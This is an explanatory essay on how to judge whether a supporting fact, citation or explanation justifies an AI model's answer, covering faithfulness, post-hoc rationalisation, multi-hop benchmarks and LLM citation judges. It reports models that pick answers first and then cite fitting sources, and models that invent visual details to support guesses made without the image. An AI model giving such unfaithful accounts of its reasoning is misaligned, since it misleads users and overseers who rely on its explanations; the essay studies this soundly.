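# How to judge whether a supporting fact justifies an AI model's answer

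## What would it take for a supporting fact to justify an answer?

AI systems that answer questions often offer a fact, a quotation, a cited source or a few sentences of explanation in support of an answer. Here, *supporting fact* means any statement, passage or source that a system presents for this purpose. A supporting fact may let a reader check the answer, show how the system arrived at it, or both.

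Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *FVQA*, described a set of questions about pictures that call for outside knowledge. One photograph shows a red object on the ground, and the question is what people can use that object for. Their system answered "Firefighting" and gave a supporting fact: "Fire hydrant can be used for fighting fires." It looks like a good reason. Whether it is one depends on four separate questions:

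- Is the fact true?
- Does it support the answer?
- Does it convince people?
- Did the model use it to reach the answer?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a good argument needs premises that are true, or at least acceptable, and a conclusion that follows from them. A reader can check whether a fact is true without looking at the model or the question. This check matters because sources of facts can include debatable claims. The three public knowledge bases that Wang and colleagues used contain an entry stating that lighthouses are used for signalling danger, but also entries stating that weddings are romantic and that an apple is better than a vitamin pill. A true fact can also be irrelevant to the answer, as when the fact that cats climb trees is given to support an answer about a red object.

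### The missing premise

The hydrant fact is about hydrants in general, but the question is about one object in a photograph. Connecting them requires the premise that the red object is a fire hydrant. Let H(x) mean "x is a fire hydrant", F(x) mean "people can use x for fighting fires", and *a* be the red object. The fact is the rule that H(x) implies F(x) for every x. F(*a*) follows from this rule and H(*a*) together, but not from the rule alone.

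Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of someone who says you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. The advice follows logically only if the speaker adds the rule that you should take an umbrella when the report predicts rain. The hydrant case differs because the system states the rule but omits the particular fact needed to apply it.

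That particular has to come from the picture. Photographs can serve as premises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the Phoenix mission to Mars: two images of the same dig, taken four Martian days apart, showed that a white crust had vanished, and NASA's scientists concluded that it was water ice. Anyone assessing their argument has to look at the images. Anyone judging the model's answer has to look at the picture too, because an encyclopedia can't show whether the red object is a hydrant. If the object is a post box, the hydrant fact is still true but doesn't support the answer. The same applies if it is a fire extinguisher, even though the answer then happens to be right.

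Evidence *supports* an answer if, together with any stated premises, it makes the answer true or likely. Often it can only make the answer likely. If the photograph leaves a one-in-ten chance that the object is a post box, the hydrant fact is just as uncertain.

Leaving out an obvious premise is normal and saves time. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) summarises the linguist Anne Reboul's argument that it also persuades, because readers who have to reconstruct an unstated message take it for their own and believe it more readily. Reboul was writing about manipulation in human communication, so applying her argument to AI answers is a guess. But a reader might see the word "hydrant", fill in "and that is one", and never look back at the photograph.

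### Plausibility and faithfulness

Scholars of argument have long contrasted persuading a reader with justifying a claim. Research on AI explanations adds a third concern, the process inside the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the two terms that the field still uses. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its answer.

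An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that developers train on explanations written by people and then use to explain another model's decisions. The generator learns to produce the sort of thing a person would say, but nothing in that training ties its sentences to what the other model did. Neither term refers to whether the answer is correct, so an explanation that accurately describes a bad inference is still faithful.

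Epistemologists have a concept similar to faithfulness called the basing relation, which is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors who sat through the same trial and have the same good evidence of the defendant's guilt. One believes he is guilty because of the evidence, and the other because he looks suspicious. Only the first juror's belief is based on the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common analysis of this link is that the reason causes the belief.

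A supporting fact can help cause an answer without justifying it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills his tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but it is no evidence for it. Turri adds a juror who reasons from the right evidence, but only because a tea-leaf reading convinced her that it points to guilt. A similar problem can arise for models, whether or not they have beliefs. The words "fire hydrant" in a model's input might push it towards "firefighting" by mere association, without the model identifying the object and applying the rule. The fact would have influenced the answer, but not in the way a reader assumes.

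Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. Every method would therefore fail a strict test. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same graded view. The weakness of this approach is that Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal measure for others to develop, and "sufficiently faithful to be useful" has no meaning until someone specifies the use.

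The hydrant example shows why degrees of justification are hard to avoid. A model might lean towards "firefighting" partly because it recognises a hydrant and partly because red things in its training pictures were often related to fire. Either reason might have been enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a table held up by four corner legs, with a centre leg that would hold it up without them. If so, the hydrant fact contributes to the answer even though removing it would not change the answer.

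### When the reason comes after the answer

*Post-hoc rationalisation* means producing a justification for an answer that was reached on other grounds. Suppose a model guesses "firefighting" from the colour red and then gives the hydrant fact as its reason. The fact is true, it supports the answer (given the photograph), and most readers would find it convincing, but the model did not use it to reach the answer. Researchers who study citations usually call this post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe models that settle on an answer and then look for a passage similar enough to cite.

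The order in which a model writes its answer and a supporting fact does not establish whether the fact led to the answer. Some systems explain their answers after giving them, and others explain first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that even reasoning written before an answer may rationalise an answer the model had already reached. A model can also state its answer first and then give the fact that led to it.

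A fact may or may not support the answer, and the model may or may not have used the fact, which gives four cases. In each, the object is a hydrant, the answer is "firefighting", and the stated fact is true.

| | The model used the fact | The model did not use the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The fact supports the answer** | The model recognises a hydrant, applies what it has learned about hydrants, and gives the hydrant fact. | The model guesses from the colour red, then recites the hydrant fact. |
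| **The fact does not support the answer** | The model guesses from the colour red and gives as its ground "The object is red." | The model guesses from the colour red, then adds that hydrants often stand on pavements. |

Three of the four cases contain the same guess and differ only in the next sentence. The one where the colour is given as the reason for the guess is the most faithful of the three, and probably looks the silliest. The guess with the hydrant fact attached reads exactly like the sound case to its left. A reader who has only the output cannot tell them apart, and neither can a fact-checker or someone scoring the answers for accuracy.

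*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar grid for citations. Its vocabulary differs in one respect, which is that the source must both support the statement and influence it for the citation to be faithful, so only the top left case would qualify.

Models do something very like guessing and reciting. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about pictures without providing the pictures. Across 20 categories of question, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The models seldom mentioned a shortcut in their written reasoning. More often, they described an image from which the chosen answer would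 follow, inventing the kind of premise that was missing in the hydrant example.

The experiment is limited because a model that can answer without a picture may still use one when it has it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by pairing each question with the right image, a blank image, or a real image of the same kind from another question. A model not trained for the task answers in all three conditions, though only its answer to the right image rests on evidence. Across ten base models, additional training cut the rate of baseless answers from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%, and eliminated them for blank images. The remaining baseless answers came mostly from the similar but wrong images. The trained models also declined to answer some questions that were paired with the right image.

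### The forms that evidence takes

Supporting evidence comes in several forms, some easier to test than others. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found three main classes of textual explanation in 65 datasets: highlights, free text and structured explanations.

The hydrant fact is one of the structured ones. A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple, made up of two concepts and a named relation between them, such as "cat", "capable of" and "climbing trees". A *rationale*, which many researchers call a highlight, is a part of the input marked as the evidence for an answer, such as some words of a document or the patch of the photograph that contains the hydrant. Because it is part of the input, an experimenter can delete it and see what happens. A *free-text explanation* justifies an answer in ordinary sentences. It can include the missing premise ("this is a fire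 hydrant, and firefighters connect hoses to it"), but also things that appear nowhere in the input, so there may be nothing to delete. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. It might go from the shape of the object to "hydrant" and then to "firefighting".

The remaining form is the retrieved passage. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search component fetches passages from a collection, such as an encyclopedia or a company's files, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model uses them to write its answer, often with citations. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the name, contrasts this outside collection with *parametric memory*, which is what a model can recall from training without any supplied document. People can read the collection, correct it,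 or swap it for a newer one, but they can't simply read what is in parametric memory, because training spreads that knowledge over the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A model with retrieval can get the same answer from a supplied document or from what it already knew. Wallat and colleagues use the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. One supplied document states that it is Berlin, which the model almost certainly knew already. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites that document, we can't tell from the output whether it read the answer there or recalled it and then found a document that agreed.

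Models can also answer from parametric memory when the evidence contradicts it. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one altered to make a count unusual, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. The models' scores fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and most of their errors gave the usual number. These models had the picture in their input, so the result fills part of the gap left by the missing-image experiments.

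### What each relation is for

A person who asks what the red object in a photograph is for needs a fact that is true and supports the answer. If the photograph shows a hydrant and hydrants are for fighting fires, the answer is justified, regardless of how the model reached it. The same is true for a student with a cited source, provided the student opens the source.

Plausibility has a more limited use, since people can do little with an explanation they cannot follow. But how convincing an explanation is depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a layperson may accept a diagnosis phrased in technical terms where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

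Faithfulness matters when someone uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the model on the next picture, how to repair it, or whether to contest its decision. The model that guesses from the color red will fail on a yellow hydrant, and a developer who thought the model relied on the fact it gave would look for the fault in the wrong place.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate. In their medical example, the model lists the clinical evidence for and against candidate diagnoses, and the doctor decides. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the doctor can check the evidence against the patient's record and act on it, whatever produced the list. The rule fits much better when people rely on the explanation itself, as in the case that worried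 Jacovi and Goldberg. In that case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If it isn't, the defendant can disprove the stated reason and the prediction may not change.

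## Does matching the recorded fact show that the model reasoned from it?

Researchers often test supporting facts by recording an answer and a supporting fact for each question in a set, then counting how often a system gives the same fact. Once people have recorded these, a program can score every later system. A match is good evidence that the fact bears on the question, but much weaker evidence that the model used it. A mismatch doesn't show that the model ignored the fact it gave.

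### A system that has to use its fact

FVQA, by Wang and colleagues, dates from 2016. Its scores are out of date, but its data and the system that came with it show clearly how these tests work. Thirty-eight volunteers wrote the questions. Each picked something visible in a picture, chose a correct and relevant fact about it from the knowledge bases, and wrote a question that needed both. The answer had to be one of the two concepts in the fact. The dataset has 5,826 questions about 2,190 pictures, based on 4,216 different facts.

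Three people then checked the questions independently. At least two of them judged that 97.6% of the questions needed outside knowledge, and for those questions they considered over 99% of the recorded facts valuable for answering. However, nobody asked them whether a different fact would have been equally useful.

One question about a picture of a dog and a cat was "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?" The system first runs image-recognition models, which list the dog and the cat. A classifier then sorts the question into one of 32 query types. The type determines the relation to look for ("capable of"), the kind of thing it applies to (an object), and which half of the fact is the answer (here, the thing in the picture). The query returns every fact that fits: dogs can play frisbee, cats can chase rats, and cats can climb trees. The system then picks the fact that shares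 the most words with the question and answers with the thing in the picture, "cat".

This system takes its answer from the fact, so it cannot choose an answer first and then find a fact to support it. But it may still choose the fact for a poor reason. In the hydrant question, the answer is the half of the fact that isn't in the picture, and an object can have several uses. The system ranks the possible answers by how often each occurred in its training data, so "firefighting" may have come first only because it was a common answer.

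### What the gap between answers and facts implies

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the system, which differ in how they get the query type. All figures are percentages of the test questions.

| Query type | Right answer | Recorded fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's first choice | 52.56 | 38.76 | 13.80 |
| The classifier's three likeliest choices | 56.91 | 41.12 | 15.79 |
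| The correct type, supplied by the researchers | 63.63 | 56.31 | 7.32 |

The middle row is the system's main result. People who could look things up answered 77.99% correctly.

The system answered 56.91% of the questions correctly, but it can have had both the right answer and the recorded fact on at most 41.12%. So on at least 15.79% of the questions, or about 28% of those it answered correctly, it used some other fact. The true share may be higher, because the system can find the recorded fact and still take its answer from the wrong half of it.

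Some of those other facts were probably bad reasons. In the tree example, the fact that cats can chase rats also yields "cat", but it doesn't support the answer. Others were probably as good as the recorded ones. Supplying the correct query type roughly halves the difference, which suggests that many of the other facts came from searching under a similar relation, such as "related to" instead of "used for". The score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Since this system always uses the fact it gives, a mismatch here never means that the fact went unused.

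### Scores for text

Answers drawn from text often rest on several sentences, so researchers give partial credit. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions for *HotpotQA* by showing crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for a question that needed both. Questions that draw on facts from more than one place are called multi-hop. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer. In one of the two standard tests, a system gets the two paragraphs mixed with eight others.

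One question asks for the earlier band of a musician in the rock group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other connects Wood to the band Malfunkshun. The worker marked five sentences.

The score for supporting facts, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the system's sentences that the worker also marked, and recall (R) is the share of the worker's sentences that the system found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a system marks four sentences, three of which are among the worker's five. P is 3/4, R is 3/5, and F1 is 0.67. HotpotQA also has a joint F1, which uses the same formula but first multiplies P and R by the precision and recall of the answer's words. If the system answers "band Malfunkshun", one of its two words is right (P = 1/2) and nothing is missing (R = 1). Joint precision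 is then 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375, joint recall is 1 × 3/5 = 0.6, and joint F1 is 0.46.

On this scale, multiplied by 100, the first baseline system scored 58.99 for answers, 66.62 for supporting facts and 41.37 jointly. The joint score is still used, and it helps detect when a system's answers improve but its choice of supporting facts gets worse. *Compiled Memory* (2026), for example, describes an early attempt to improve GPT-4o's performance that raised its answer F1 but lowered its supporting-fact F1. However, the joint score only checks that both outputs are right, so a model that recalls "Malfunkshun" from training and then marks the five sentences gets full marks.

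A model may not need to read much to mark the recorded sentences. According to *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021), 60.0% of the recorded sentences in HotpotQA's training set are the first sentence of their passage.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked rationales, and proposed scores for how well a model's rationales overlap with them. One score divides the number of words marked by both the person and the model by the number marked by either, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If the person marks six words and the model marks eight, five of them shared, the result is 5/9, or 0.56, which is a match. If the model marks ten words and still shares only five, the result is 5/11, or 0.45, which is too low. The benchmark also has a more forgiving score, the F1 for individual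 words.

DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement of this kind measures plausibility and doesn't establish that the model relied on the rationale. They proposed separate scores for reliance, based on deleting text. Their results for film reviews show that a model can rely on words that match the human rationales poorly. The first part of the model they tested selects words, and the second part sees only those words when it judges whether the review is positive, so the judgement depends on the selected words. A version that learned without human rationales scored 0.920 on the judgements, but its overlap F1 with the human rationales was 0.012. Its word-level F1 was 0.322, so it picked some of the same words but seldom the same passages.

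### Several facts may justify one answer

In one of FVQA's failure cases, the system was shown a photograph of a kitchen and asked what a person can do there. It answered "cooking" and gave the supporting fact that a kitchenette is for cooking. The recorded answer was "preparing food", and the recorded fact was that a kitchenette is for preparing food, so the system got no credit for its answer or its fact.

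When the supporting facts are text passages, a single passage can sometimes replace the recorded pair. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) uses the example of asking who was president of the United States in the year World War II began. The question is meant to be answered from two passages, one that dates the start of the war to 1939 and another that names Roosevelt as president in 1939. But a third passage may give the answer by itself, and a model that cites only that passage gets a supporting-fact score of zero even though its reason is equally good.

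Recording every good reason would fix this, but it is expensive. The rationales in ERASER are generally enough to justify the answer, but they may not include all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues paid for more complete marking on parts of some test sets. Yang and colleagues instead had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions, and compared the original worker with whichever new one agreed best. The answer and the supporting sentences both matched exactly on only 52.30% of the questions, or 84.60% when they used the best-agreeing workers for each question. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness, but Yang and colleagues also suggest that choosing supporting facts is more subjective than answering.

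Which words people mark as important also depends on who they are and what they are told. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, paid crowd workers to mark the important words in questions and film reviews. When workers needed a past approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the submissions for the questions had no words marked, compared with about 1.7% when the requirement was 95%. Among reliable workers, those who saw examples with whole phrases marked chose longer passages, and those told to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence chose the fewest words. Some explanation methods scored better against one set of markings than another.

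### Right facts that the model never connected

A model can also find all the recorded facts without using one to interpret another. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning. Their example asks which country gained independence in the year the Cold War started. One passage says the Cold War started in 1947, and another says India gained independence in 1947. A sound approach gets the year from the Cold War passage and uses it to select the India passage. But if India is the only country whose independence is dated in the material, a model can answer "India" without looking at the Cold War passage. It can select that passage separately because the question mentions the Cold War, and then both its answer and its facts match the record.

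The test for this works as follows when there are two supporting passages:

1. Remove the first supporting passage and have the model answer the question from what is left.
2. Put it back, remove the second one, and have the model answer again.
3. Of the two answers, keep the one the model gave with more confidence. Pool the supporting facts it picked in the two runs.
4. Score the result in the usual way. For each question, take the lower of this score and the model's score with all the passages.
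5. Subtract the average from the model's ordinary score. The remainder is the part that Trivedi and colleagues attribute to combining facts.

The model never receives both supporting passages together in steps 1 and 2, so any score it gets there doesn't require connecting them. With more than two supporting passages, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups and needs only one division to succeed.

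XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. It could earn 54.4 of those points from the incomplete material, leaving 17.5 for combining facts. A much simpler baseline had about the same remainder, so most of XLNet's apparent gain over it came from better shortcuts. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran a model that can only read one paragraph at a time. As expected, its score on the incomplete material was nearly identical to its ordinary score.

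The supporting facts were even easier to identify from the incomplete material. XLNet, when trained on it, identified the recorded paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the recorded sentences with an F1 of 75.7. A model can therefore get a high supporting-fact score on HotpotQA without connecting the facts.

XLNet could earn the 54.4 points without connecting the passages, but this doesn't prove that it failed to connect them when it had both. Trivedi and colleagues also warn that their test is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts. A model that remembers when the Cold War began, in 1947, can combine that date with the passage on India, and the test will still count its reasoning as disconnected. This problem matters far more for today's models, which have memorised much of Wikipedia, than it did for XLNet.

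Models designed for multi-hop questions did little better. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, tested four models, two of them built for such questions. Their answer scores were 71.7 to 76.2 on the ordinary material and 44.5 to 50.3 on the incomplete material. A new training method lowered the score on the incomplete material for three of the models and raised it for the fourth.

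### Asking whether the evidence is complete

Trivedi and colleagues proposed a harder test, which they call contrastive support sufficiency. It presents each question with three sets of passages. One contains both supporting passages, and the other two each lack one of them. The model must identify which sets are sufficient, and gets credit for its answer only if it is right about all three. If the Cold War passage is missing, a model that judges passages separately may accept one about a war that began in 1950, even though the year no longer fits. The F1 score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7 under this test.

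A model can sometimes detect an incomplete set of passages without reasoning from them. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier using features such as word overlap and length could usually detect when a supporting passage was missing. Trivedi and colleagues kept the number of passages equal, but that doesn't restore the missing word overlap with the question. The alternative is to keep every passage and break the chain of reasoning by changing a name in one of them. Even then, a scorer that rated only how natural each passage sounded ranked the complete set above the broken one in 99.7% of HotpotQA pairs. The 11 systems under evaluation did so in 73.2% to 99.8% of pairs.

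To separate the effect of editing the text from the effect of breaking the chain, Han and colleagues added a version with the name changed in both passages, which keeps the chain intact. On a second set of HotpotQA questions, the editing affected five of the six trained systems more than the broken chain did.

### Current models

Much stronger models still answer many of these questions when a piece of the recorded evidence is missing. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on HotpotQA. On average, they answered 81.2% of the questions correctly with all the passages and 69.7% with one recorded piece of support removed. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy (81.5%). When a model had answered correctly with all the passages, removing a piece of support led to a wrong answer only 16.6% of the time.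 The figure was 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue, two similar collections of questions.

A model may give the correct answer from memory rather than by reasoning from the recorded fact. *CRiT-QA* (2026) gives the example of a language model that received no passages but correctly named the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A model can answer other questions from cues in a single paragraph.

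Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to close these routes. They replaced the people and things in each question with invented ones, and added complete chains of facts that lead to a different answer. In one question, a man's son wrote a manuscript held in one museum and his nephew wrote a manuscript held in another, so the model has to check which relative the question is about. The models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of these questions correctly, but removing one piece of support from a question they had answered correctly now led to a wrong answer 94.4% of the time.

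A smaller experiment on 73 questions shows where the change came from. The rate rose from 23.3% to 57.9% when the researchers rewrote the evidence with invented names, and reached 91.3% with the rival chains. So the low rates on the older collections are mostly due to the questions, and the models can combine facts when they can't find the answer any other way. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, 2026) similarly found that models that write out their reasoning first did as well with long, noisy material as with only the relevant documents.

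Models don't always combine the right facts. When the three models got a rebuilt question wrong, 64% to 70% of their wrong answers exactly matched the endpoint of a rival chain, which suggests that they followed a complete chain from the wrong relative. In a harder version with 216 questions set in long documents, 16 models scored between 26.1% and 82.6%, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest. *Omanic* (2026) pairs each of its 967 test questions with four smaller questions and their answers, so a researcher can check every step as well as the final answer and find the step where a model went wrong.

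A match is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning on some questions than on others. A model that cites the recorded sentences may not have needed them to answer a HotpotQA question about a famous band, but it almost certainly needed the facts they contain if the question was rebuilt with invented names. Even so, Tao and colleagues caution that their rate measures whether a right answer survives the removal of evidence, not whether the model used that evidence internally.

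## Does the cited evidence support the answer?

Matching only works if someone has recorded the right facts, and it gives no credit for good evidence that nobody recorded. The alternative is to judge whether the evidence the system supplied supports the answer. Researchers do this mostly with citations. *Citation correctness* means that the cited source supports the statement it is attached to, whether or not the source influenced the answer.

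### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement *s* as supported by, or attributable to, a source *P* if an ordinary listener would, at a chosen level of confidence, accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, the source is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album "Wonderwall Music" as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that paragraph because a reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the paragraph doesn't state it.

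Applying the test to a longer answer takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, had GPT-4 do this for medical answers. It turned a sentence that gave the rate of a disease for men and for women into two claims, one for each rate.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released."
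3. Pair each claim with the source cited for it.
4. Ask whether "according to the source" can truthfully precede the claim.

The score depends on how much of the answer a rater judges at once. An answer with ten details, one of them invented, scores 90% if the rater judges each detail separately and zero if the rater judges the answer as a whole. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole outputs, so one unsupported detail failed the whole output. The raters also had to confirm that they understood the output before they saw the source, because readers who have the source tend to use it to make sense of vague wording.

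The test deliberately ignores whether the source is right. A claim that accurately repeats an unreliable web page passes.

### Partial support and missing premises

Some of the largest tests of support come from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the three labels that its judges chose from:

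- Full support: the cited passage supports everything in the sentence.
- Partial support: the passage supports some of the sentence but not all of it.
- No support: the passage supports no part of the sentence.

Suppose a system answers the hydrant question with "The red object is a fire hydrant, which people can use for fighting fires" and cites a passage stating that hydrants can be used for fighting fires. The passage supports the second half of the answer but doesn't mention the object in the photograph, so a strict rater would choose partial support. A rater who has looked at the photograph may choose full support without noticing that the identification came from the photograph.

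Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to be strict and to assume nothing beyond the text, but they acknowledged that raters' background knowledge would still affect their verdicts. In one of their examples, the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes is based on a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the source doesn't say that these three films make up the trilogy. A rater who knows the films will assume they do without noticing, and one who doesn't may reject the claim.

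*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses a stricter rule. Its LLM judge may combine several sources but may not infer missing premises, and a source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support. The judge separately assesses whether all the available evidence supports the claim, so a good source found elsewhere doesn't improve the verdict on a bad citation. Under this rule, the hydrant sentence would be fully supported if the system cited both the passage and the photograph.

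Raters must accept some unstated premises. Even the Harrison example requires the reader to assume that "his" in "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison. Raters therefore need to agree on which assumptions are too obvious to state, but rules for this are hard to write in advance for every topic.

### Citation precision and recall

To score a whole answer, TREC gives each pair of a sentence *a* and a cited passage *d* a value *s*(*a*, *d*): 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The two scores divide the same total by different numbers:

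- Weighted precision = (sum of the values of all judged citations) / (number of judged citations)
- Weighted recall = (sum of the values of all judged citations) / (number of sentences)

These formulas assume that judges check at most one citation per sentence, as they did at TREC. Here is a three-sentence answer to the hydrant question:

| Sentence | Cited passage | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The red object is a fire hydrant, which people can use for fighting fires. | States that hydrants can be used for fighting fires | 0.5 |
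| Firefighters connect hoses to hydrants. | States that firefighters do this | 1 |
| The hydrants in this city are all red. | Describes the water pressure in hydrants | 0 |

Precision is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5, and recall is the same. If the system drops the useless citation from the third sentence, precision rises to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, while recall stays at 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Bad citations lower precision, and sentences that lack a good one lower recall. If a lenient rater then makes an unspoken assumption about the photograph and gives the first sentence full support, precision rises to a perfect 2 / 2 = 1 and recall to 2 / 3 = 0.67.

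A high precision score can also come from unnecessary citations. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in "The Choice", was in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the title and for its being a novel, but none for "three months", which is what the person asked about. Claims that only repeat the question are easy to support with citations, so they can raise the average without helping the reader.

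### Automatic judges

Checking citations by hand is slow because someone has to read every source. The older way to automate it uses an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text (here, the source) implies another (the claim). More recent work mostly uses an LLM judge, a language model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions. TREC used GPT-4o as its judge in 2024. The model's instructions suggested the same "according to the citation" test that people use, and it returned one of the three labels without an explanation.

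Both kinds of judge make mistakes. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark of yes-or-no support judgements, even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached an F1 of only about 80%. That model is old, but newer judges still have to decide what a source implies but doesn't state, and people disagree about that too.

### How closely LLM judges match people

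The TREC 2024 study covered 45 submissions on 36 topics. NIST's judges labelled 10,907 pairs of a sentence and the first passage it cited, and GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. For 22 topics, the judges did not see GPT-4o's labels, and for the other 14 they saw its label before choosing their own. The shares below are calculated from Thakur and colleagues' counts.

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
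|---|---|---|---|
| People working from scratch | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o on the same pairs | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| People who saw GPT-4o's label | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o on the same pairs | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

When people worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the people and GPT-4o had each used the three labels as often as they did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 34% of the pairs. Kappa is therefore about (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33, which is low.

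GPT-4o was also more lenient than people. In the most common kind of disagreement, which accounted for 15.1% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose partial support where the person chose none. With the usual weights of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, citations averaged 0.53 when people judged them and 0.64 when GPT-4o did.

The two agreed much more closely on how the systems ranked. Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was above 0.79. The rankings therefore agreed on roughly nine out of ten pairs. This is possible because a judge that is equally lenient with every system raises all the scores without changing their order, and random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of sentences.

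### Anchoring and the problem of a correct label

Agreement rose to 72%, a kappa of about 0.57, when people saw GPT-4o's label first. They may have anchored on the label, staying close to a judgement they had already seen, or the label may have helped them notice a supporting phrase they would have missed. The topics also differed between the two conditions and may have been easier in the second. An experiment could separate anchoring from the difference in topics by giving two groups the same pairs and showing the labels to only one group. Until someone does that, the 72% is weak evidence that GPT-4o is a good judge, because people saw its labels before giving their own.

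To find out who was right when GPT-4o and a human judge disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge a sample of 537 disputed pairs from scratch. When the first judge had seen GPT-4o's labels, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 52% of the disputed pairs (kappa 0.27) and with the first judge on 37% (kappa 0.07). When the first judge had worked from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% (kappa 0.29) and with the first judge on 31% (kappa −0.03).

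These kappas come only from pairs on which the first human and GPT-4o disagreed, so they don't measure how well two people agree in general. Whenever the third judge sided with GPT-4o, that judge contradicted the first human. If the third judge had also accepted every label on which the first human and GPT-4o agreed, the two people would have matched on that 56% of the from-scratch pairs, plus 31% of the remaining 44%, or about 70% in total. That is a rough upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower.

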